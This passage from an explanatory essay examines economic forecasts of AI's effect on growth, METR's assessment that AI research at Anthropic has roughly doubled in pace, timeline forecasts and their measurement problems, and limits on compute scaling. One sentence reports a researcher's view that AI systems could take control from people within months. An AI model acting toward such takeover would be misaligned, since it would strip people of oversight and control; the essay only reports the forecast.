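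*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the essay underestimates how much superintelligent AI could change. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise because they consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They also say that their view and that of *AI 2027* rest on such different accounts of cause and effect that if their own view is wrong, it is probably completely wrong.

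### How much of the economy AI touches

Economists have turned the case for modest effects into arithmetic. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, and separately Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Both papers used the same formula:

productivity gain = share of output affected × cost saving

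If AI affects 10% of output and makes that work 30% cheaper, productivity rises by 3%. Acemoglu estimated a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, while Aghion and Bunel estimated 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs to these estimates. Multiplying the first three rows of the table gives the share of output affected.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
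|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Share of output affected | 2.5% | 17.1% | 6.9 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

The biggest reason the two results differ is the share of tasks they assume is exposed to AI. If Acemoglu had assumed 60% and changed nothing else, his result would have tripled to 2%. If he had changed only the cost saving, to Aghion and Bunel's figure, his result would have risen to about 1%.

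The share of tasks exposed to AI depends mainly on what AI can do, while the share that is profitable to automate also depends on firms and their costs. Both papers date from 2024, when models could do much less, so later progress casts more doubt on Acemoglu's exposure figure than on his other inputs. His figure for profitable tasks is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, and better models alone may not raise it much.

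The formula gives a one-off rise in the level of productivity. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this kind of gain with the one from the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while people were adopting it. Once most people had it, output per hour stayed higher but growth returned to normal.

Measured productivity can fall at first, while firms spend time and money reorganising. Brookings (2026) calls this pattern a J-curve and cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in which about 90% of firms reported no effect from AI on productivity or employment so far.

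### Bottlenecks

The cost savings in these estimates are moderate. Much better AI might do its share of the work almost for free, and a simple formula shows how much that would help.

Suppose that making a product takes a fixed amount of work, and that AI makes a share s of that work k times as fast. The rest takes as long as before. The time needed falls from 1 to (1 − s) + s/k, so output from the same number of hours is multiplied by

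1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes half the work ten times as fast, s is 0.5, k is 10 and output rises 1.8-fold. If k is 100, output rises 1.98-fold. Even an unlimited speed-up only doubles output, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before. The doubling adds 7.2% a year to growth if it takes ten years, and 4.7% if it takes fifteen.

Epoch AI estimates that people could do 34% of US work tasks remotely. If AI did all of those tasks instantly and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 52%, or 4.2% a year if spread over ten years.

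The work that AI does not speed up also takes a growing share of the time. In the example with a tenfold speed-up, the half that AI does not touch accounts for 91% of the remaining hours. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, the economist Luis Garicano cited the trials and approvals that new drugs need as such a bottleneck.

As automated goods become cheap, people also spend a larger share of their income on things that still need human work, such as care. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it holds down growth in the whole economy even when some industries improve very quickly. Coey (2025) points out that slow overall growth is therefore compatible with radical change across large parts of the economy and big gains in living standards. So the bottleneck argument supports a forecast of moderate GDP growth, but it gives little reason to expect any particular job to stay much the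 same.

### Why very capable AI might still mean growth of 4% to 5%

Some economists expect moderate growth even though they think AI is advancing rapidly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, compared with about 2% in advanced economies now.

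Moll and Imas recommend considering how rich a country will be before considering its growth rate. A country that becomes twice as rich in fifteen years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. They suspect that many people who predict double-digit growth would not predict those levels if asked directly.

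The bottleneck formula shows how much even their baseline requires of AI. At 2% growth a year, output rises by about 35% in fifteen years without AI. To double output instead, AI has to multiply it by a further 1.49, which means speeding up a third of all work without limit. For growth of 10% a year over the same period, AI would have to do this to about two-thirds of all work.

Moll and Imas do not claim that economic theory rules out such growth. In a standard textbook model, automation can cause a growth explosion by replacing labour, which is limited, with capital, which firms can keep adding. But they argue that five assumptions would all have to hold in practice:

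- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, rather than on personal contact, messy jobs or goods that need scarce physical inputs.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much of the value it creates.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

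The third assumption fails in the UK government's Transformation Economy scenario, where consumers spend less as people lose their jobs.

Moll has also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than the forecast, because if growth peaked at 12%, the forecast would be wrong but Moll would still win the bet.

### A model in which growth reaches 15%

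*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the US economy up to 2030, built for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI developer Anthropic. The model includes bottlenecks and slow adoption, but growth still passes 15% a year in one of its three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely each scenario is.

The model works in five steps:

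1. Multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of occasions on which people use AI for them. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put these at 14% and 10%, so people did 1.4% of all work with AI.
2. Multiply the result by the gain each time people use AI and by labour's 60% share of income. This is the same task formula that Acemoglu used, and it gives the approximate rise in productivity.
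3. Split AI's work into what it does alone and what it does with a worker. When AI works alone, income moves from workers to the owners of capital, and firms need more capital, such as chips.
4. Move displaced workers to other jobs. Only office, professional, management and sales jobs, which employ 62% of workers, are exposed to AI. A software engineer cannot become an electrician overnight, so some people are unemployed in the meantime.
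5. Increase research spending in line with GDP, so that a richer economy produces slightly more new ideas.

The 1.4% figure is deliberately low. It gives half weight to work in which AI only assists, and leaves out tasks for which people rarely use AI. Todd's figure of 5.7% for the end of 2025 is a different measure.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
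| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of occasions on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
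| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The substantial scenario is close to Moll and Imas's baseline. In the extreme scenario, wages in the exposed jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in other jobs are 34% higher because those workers have become relatively scarce. Total labour income hardly changes, so almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up the exposed workers' losses, but Korinek and colleagues note that no country has made a transfer of that size in response to new technology.

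The model's result depends most on the share of all work done with AI. This is clearest in its equations if displaced workers find new jobs immediately. GDP is then 1.6% higher with all the modest assumptions. Raising only the share of work done with AI, from 4% to 30%, makes GDP about 13% higher, while keeping that share at 4% and changing all the other assumptions to their extreme values makes it only about 4.5% higher. With all the extreme assumptions, GDP is about 43% higher, compared with the published 32%, which takes account of people who are out of work.

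The share of work done with AI depends on both capability and use, and the slow-absorption view is mainly about use. If AI becomes as capable as in the extreme scenario but people use it on only 20% of the possible occasions, GDP is about 12% higher instead of 43%, again leaving out unemployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the model and still reject the extreme scenario, because that scenario assumes that use rises from 10% to 60% of occasions in three and a half years.

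The model also produces more growth than the bottleneck formula. In the extreme scenario, where 30% of work is done 2.2 times as fast, the formula gives a rise in output of about 20%. The model gives 32%, because work that AI does alone requires capital but none of a worker's time. The size of the rise therefore depends heavily on how quickly firms can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the amount of capital rises by 3% for each 1% rise in the return on it. If it rises by only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher than without AI, and the average wage is 9% lower.

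The extreme scenario weakens one of Moll and Imas's points. They include explosive technological progress among the conditions for double-digit growth, but the model reaches 15% growth with almost none. By 2030, its stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. However, the model assumes some of their other conditions are met. It leaves out falls in consumer demand and catastrophic risks, and has AI spread quickly through most office work.

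The model by Korinek and colleagues also gives little evidence about whether such growth could last. On the paths they assume, the share of work done with AI rises from about 17% to 30% in 2029 alone, and the 15.4% growth rate is for that year. The model stops in 2030, partly because it does not include progress in robots.

Anthropic offers an online version, *What will our economic future look like?*, in which readers can set the main assumptions. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected. The median respondent thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do six of eight named tasks as well as a professional, but that people would use it for only 40% of the work it could do. Based on respondents' answers, the model gives a median rise in GDP of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario.

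### What happens if the bottleneck keeps shrinking

The bottleneck argument is weak because it depends on s, the share of work that AI speeds up, staying fixed. The limit on output doubles each time the share of work that AI doesn't speed up halves. Output can at most double if s is 50%, quadruple if s is 75%, and rise tenfold if s is 90%.

Growth would accelerate even if s, the share of work AI does, rose steadily. If AI took over another 10% of all work each year and did that work instantly, going from 50% to 60% would raise output by 25%, from 60% to 70% by 33%, and from 80% to 90% by 100%. Bottlenecks therefore keep growth moderate only if s rises slowly or stops rising.

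*AI and explosive growth redux* reports that this effect can be strong in GATE, Epoch AI's own economic model, where growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. In the bottleneck formula, 20% growth would require s, the automated share of tasks, to rise from 30% to about 42% in one year, almost the same pace as in the last year of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

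History gives some support to those who expect s to rise slowly. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that the main benefit of past automation came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The share of work done by machines has therefore been rising for a long time, yet US income per person has grown only about 2% a year over the past century. Jones and Tonetti argue that weak links, the tasks that improve slowly, can prevent a growth explosion. Charles Jones also worked on the Anthropic Institute's model, so the two papers differ more in their assumptions about AI than in their economics.

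New work can also slow the rise in s. Korinek and colleagues cite research finding that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but replaced only about half of the automated tasks from 1987 to 2017. Their extreme scenario assumes that no new tasks appear. Physical work sets another limit. If AI instantly did all the work in the exposed office and professional jobs and nothing else, output could rise at most 2.7-fold. Larger gains would require capable robots.

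However, past machines could do only a few kinds of task, so the historical record may be a poor guide to a technology that can learn many. Technologists and economists may disagree because they give that record different weight. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that they remain far apart even when they have an incentive to agree, and suggests the reason may be their starting assumptions rather than their beliefs about AI.

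Economists can measure how quickly AI takes over work. To raise economic growth from 2% to 10% for one year, AI would have to take over about another 7% of all work in that year, even if it did the work instantly. Korinek and colleagues' low estimate of the total share AI had taken over by mid-2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, was 1.4%.

That figure fits the slow view, but it does not rule out the extreme scenario, which starts from the same 1.4%. Almost all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities increase and how fast AI spreads through the economy.

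## The view that AI research will speed itself up

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI can repeatedly improve itself. Other forecasters expect ordinary scaling to lead to this. In their view, as developers train better models, the models become good at the tasks that make up AI research, such as writing training code, running experiments and analysing results. The developers then use those models to build the next ones sooner than people could alone. Past trends come mostly from years in which people did nearly all of this research, so a forecaster who simply extends them would underestimate the pace of progress.

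Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until AI is far more capable than any person, called an intelligence explosion. AI could take over the research without causing an explosion. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if there is no further acceleration.

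The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is the best-known scenario of this kind. In it, AI goes from doing all of a leading company's coding to being superintelligent within 2027. In February 2026, the project's Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the same sequence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace. They also expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly, which would delay the sequence further unless AI's own contribution compensated. In November 2026, they concluded that AI's contribution had made up the difference.

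### METR's assessment of Anthropic

They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from August 12 to October 29, with staff time equal to about two and a half full-time people. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training compute, staffing, AI use and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

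Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold details that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered to a conclusion, but not what had been removed. Readers can therefore partly check the benchmark analysis, but must take much of the rest on trust.

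METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark results come from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| METR's estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
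| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made almost two years' worth of its former progress in one year. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumptions behind the index, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

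Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace of progress before and after it. The newer internal models continued to score above the old trend, which makes a lasting increase in the pace more likely.

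Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making its later gains look larger than they were. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading instead. METR's baseline could also inflate the result, because it begins six months before OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models and so includes some progress from an older, slower period.

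METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed in October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. This is the least certain part of the assessment, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher described trying many more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the main reason for the faster progress.

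Anthropic had given the public a more cautious account in August, writing that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it might do so imminently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have passed an early warning threshold.

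### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts five days after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) first separate AI's contribution from the other causes of Anthropic's speedup. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change in proportional terms, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. They estimate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

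They forecast when AI will reach two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task, and so could automate all white-collar work. All the forecasters now think the first will probably arrive in 2027, and they give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Before METR's assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given the first milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

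The forecasters used several methods, which give different dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
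| Use Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. The extrapolations in the first four rows leave out further acceleration from automation, so their predicted dates could be too late. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on data and staff from the same company.

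The February date needs particular caution because it relies on simulated futures to which the forecasters' own model had given a very low probability. They kept only these futures to match METR's estimate. In August, even the fastest version of their main model had given a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The date moved later when they also required the futures to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

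The conclusion also depends on which of METR's figures is right. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, as the data for all developers suggest, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. A result of 1.3, at the top of that range, would have given forecasters much less reason to change their dates.

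For their August method, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) take the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtract one, and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast now and the remainder doubles every six months, they would be twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and nine times as fast after two years. If it doubled once a year instead, they would be only three times as fast after two years. The group adopted this method partly because nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

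Other forecasters disagree more widely. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take control from people within six to 12 months.

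### The acceleration that began in 2024

Capabilities had already accelerated before AI could have done much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on each of four measures. The study fits each curve to the data up to a certain date, checks how well it predicts the following months, then adds another result and repeats the process. It tests predictions because a flexible curve can fit past results closely and still predict badly.

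The ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best curve overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

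Epoch AI thinks the acceleration is probably due to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, where the acceleration is clearest. However, developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute at about the same time, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

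One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, which describes progress that feeds on itself so strongly that it becomes infinite at a definite date:

capability = a + b / (t₀ − t)

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date at which the formula breaks down, and a and b set the scale. If t₀ is four years away, capability rises by b/4 over the first two years and by b/2 in the third year alone. The pair of straight lines predicts no such surge. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the lines on individual measures, so the results up to April 2026 could not show whether to expect a surge.

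The timing suggests that AI-assisted research did not originally cause the ECI's acceleration. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst points out that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers much, and suggests that developers were expanding expensive new methods from a very small base. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can raise the share to 10%. If its total compute quadruples in the same year, its compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold. Once the share is large and stops rising, that growth falls back to fourfold a year.

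Popst's explanation fits the 2024 acceleration well. It could also account for part of the later one, because a company can move compute towards a more productive method without increasing its total compute any faster. But METR's baseline already includes a year of reasoning models, so the explanation applies to the later acceleration only if developers found a second large gain of this kind after October 2025.

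### Whether the measures can show an acceleration

METR published new results on public models on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon has doubled about every 3.6 months since 2024. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer.

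According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, which means their doubling time is constant. If AI were making research faster and faster, and the time horizon responded in proportion, the doubling time should shrink. A steady doubling time of 3.6 months is very fast, but it is not by itself a sign that AI is speeding up its own research. Public models may also show the effect late, because companies use their newest models internally first.

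The models did much worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is hard to train models to choose research questions because a researcher may not learn for months whether a question was worth asking, whereas a program can check whether code runs. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

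These results fit poorly with the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in early 2027. In the typical simulation behind that forecast, AI has the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better than the public ones that METR tested, and designing evaluations is only one kind of research. But if AI produces no useful designs for one kind of experiment, people would still have to choose much of what to work on.

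The time horizon has faults, but most affect its level more than its trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results after allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, which METR had treated as exactly known. Counting failed human attempts as well as successful ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

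If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's time horizon doubles. A rise from one hour to eight hours becomes a rise from two hours to 16, which is still three doublings.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, but a typical professional would need 16 hours for the tasks recorded as taking eight. The true rise would be four doublings instead of three, so the doubling time would be three months instead of four. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

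Nguyen and Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. This could exaggerate how quickly time horizons grew while those of the best models were in that range. But GPT-5's horizon was already past two hours in August 2025, so this cannot explain rapid growth since then.

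A more basic objection to the ECI is that general capability has no natural scale. If three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130, progress seems to double in the second year. Another scale could rank them in the same order but score them 100, 110 and 120, showing no acceleration. Length does not have this problem, because two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod. There is no similar way to add one model's capability to another's.

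The ECI's formula limits the choice of scale by assuming that scores rise along an S-shaped curve and that each benchmark has a single difficulty. These assumptions are convenient, but they are not known to be true. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration moved across most of the range from 1.1 to 2.9. The claim that progress has doubled therefore depends partly on how the index is built.

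The acceleration still appears to be real, since every alternative in METR's range is above one and the evidence behind its overall judgment went beyond benchmarks. A measure with a meaningful unit, such as how long a company takes to reach a fixed level of performance with a fixed amount of compute, would be more convincing than any index of general capability.

### Three steps in the feedback loop

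Even a real doubling does not show that progress will go on accelerating. Davidson divides the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. An intelligence explosion requires the whole loop to be strong enough to keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute.

A made-up example shows what "strong enough" means. Suppose each improvement of a certain size doubles the supply of research labour. Because compute stays the same, total effort rises by only 41% (a factor of the square root of two). If the next improvement of the same size needs 30% more effort than the last, it takes 8% less time, and the one after that takes less time still. If it needs 50% more effort, it takes 6% more time, and progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

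**From better AI to more research labour.** Davidson thinks the evidence has strengthened most for this link, because a moderate rise in the ECI seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. In a test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

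Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A standard assumption in economics is that output is the product of its inputs, each raised to the power of its weight. If code has a weight of one third and nothing else changes, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

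Employees' estimates are higher, reaching 12-fold in informal polls at Anthropic in October. METR gave them little weight because people had voted without much thought. Such figures are also easy to misread. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold gain would make AI as valuable to the company as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post described that as very unlikely in April. AI labour also needs chips, so a company with a fixed supply has to divide it between running AI researchers and running their experiments.

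A shortage of compute would do the most harm at the step from more labour to more research effort. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and an experiment that takes a week to run still takes a week even if AI wrote the code in an hour. Some economists argue that extra labour achieves little unless compute grows faster too. Davidson replies that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while its compute grew no faster than before, which rules out the strongest version of their argument.

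A 1.7-fold speedup in research does not rule out a limit slightly above that, as the bottleneck formula from the previous section shows. To produce this speedup, AI has to accelerate at least 41% of research. If it accelerates 50%, it must already be doing that half 5.7 times as fast, and research could never exceed twice its original pace, however much AI improved. If it accelerates 80%, a little over twice as fast is enough for that part, and the limit is five times the original pace.

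If the 12-fold estimate were right for AI's share of the work and the whole process went only 1.7 times as fast, that share would be about 45% and the limit on the overall speedup would be only about 1.8-fold. The polls are too unreliable to support that conclusion, but the calculation shows why employees can feel an enormous gain while the company's models improve only moderately faster. This is also why Lifland and colleagues regard a 1.7-fold gain in overall progress as much more important than the same gain in employees' productivity.

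AI research is also limited because AI labour mostly consists of many copies working at the same time. A hundred copies can test a hundred separate ideas at once, but they can do little to shorten a chain of ten experiments in which each depends on the result of the one before. Better judgment could make some of those experiments unnecessary, but the models METR tested did poorly at that kind of work.

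Some of the best algorithms may also work only at large scale. If so, researchers with a fixed amount of compute could not discover or use them, however much labour they had. However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was. Davidson's view of this step has changed only slightly.

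**From more effort to better AI.** Part of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from companies putting in more effort. Davidson counts this as modest evidence that effort now yields more than forecasters had assumed. Doubting the first step lends support to this one, because if AI is not doing much of the research, the natural explanation for the faster progress is that each unit of effort has become more productive.

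That explanation would not favour an explosion if the easy gains are temporary. Popst's account implies that they are, because companies can raise the share of compute they give to a new method only once. The gains from reinforcement learning also came while total compute was growing fast, so they are weak evidence of how much researchers could achieve with a fixed amount.

Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but does not settle the question. Even the more modest outcome, a threefold speed-up, would raise the best models' gains from about 14 ECI points a year now to 42. If each doubling of the time horizon takes five points, the horizon would double about eight times in a year.

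### Gains inside laboratories first

If this view is right, the largest changes will appear inside AI companies well before they appear elsewhere. A developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without finding customers or waiting for a regulator, and its engineers already know how to use the tools. Most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow the spread of AI from companies to the rest of society, so they would do little to slow research inside a company.

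Progress could therefore be fast in laboratories and slow in hospitals and courts at the same time. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI already expect this combination, with very capable AI arriving soon but taking a long time to transform the world. Cotra proposes asking how many years of progress at the old pace fields such as batteries, robotics and materials would make in one calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. Someone who answers two and someone who answers fifty may agree about what AI will be able to do in 2028 but expect very different amounts of technological progress in the 2030s.

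The economic estimates in the previous section mostly leave out this possibility. Even Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario includes almost no extra technological progress. If automated research improved robots and shortened experiments, it would ease the physical bottlenecks that hold those estimates down. Its results would still have to go through trials, construction and investment, which an AI company doesn't control even if its own research speeds up.

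Progress is also harder for the public to see because the trend in released models shows what companies had some months earlier, and a company can use a model internally that it never releases. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. From one of the private report's main indicators, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97, a figure the public learned of in November.

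## Whether compute, data, power and money can keep growing

AI that does its own research would still need chips, electricity and investment to pay for both. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that these inputs would keep growing at about their recent rates until 2030. The table gives the projected rates and the main threat to each.

| Input | Growth per year | Growth in five years | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
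| Compute for the largest training run | 4–5x | About 1,000x | Runs cannot keep getting longer or taking a larger share of all chips |
| Training data | 2.7x | 143x | People do not write enough new text |
| Installed AI chips | 2.3x | 64x | Manufacturers cannot make chips and memory fast enough |
| Power for frontier AI | 2.1x | 41x | Sites cannot get enough electricity in time |

Epoch AI expected the chips and buildings for one of the largest training runs of 2030 to cost about $200 billion, so continued scaling also depends on money.

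### Chips and the length of training runs

Compute for the largest training run has been growing about twice as fast as the stock of chips. This is possible because the largest run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025. A developer can use a larger share of the chips or run them for longer.

The largest training run can't keep taking a bigger share of the world's AI chips, or keep getting longer, indefinitely. If its compute grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the stock of chips grows 64-fold and runs stay the same length, one run will need about 39% of all leading AI chips. If runs also get 30% longer every year, it will need only about 10%, but a run that took three months in 2025 will take 11 months in 2030. If compute for the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year and its length stays constant, it will need every leading AI chip in the world after about five and a half years. The trend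 could last until about 2030, but not much longer unless chip production speeds up.

In a conversation recorded in 2025, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI expected the growth of training compute to slow sooner. A developer that waits a few months before training can use better chips and algorithms, and a company that pretrains a model for a year can't start turning it into a product until the year is over. They thought three to six months was a reasonable length for a training run. If runs don't get longer, they expected compute to grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, which would make the largest run of 2030 about 100 to 240 times the size of the largest in 2025. The 1,000-fold increase would then come between 2031 and 2033.

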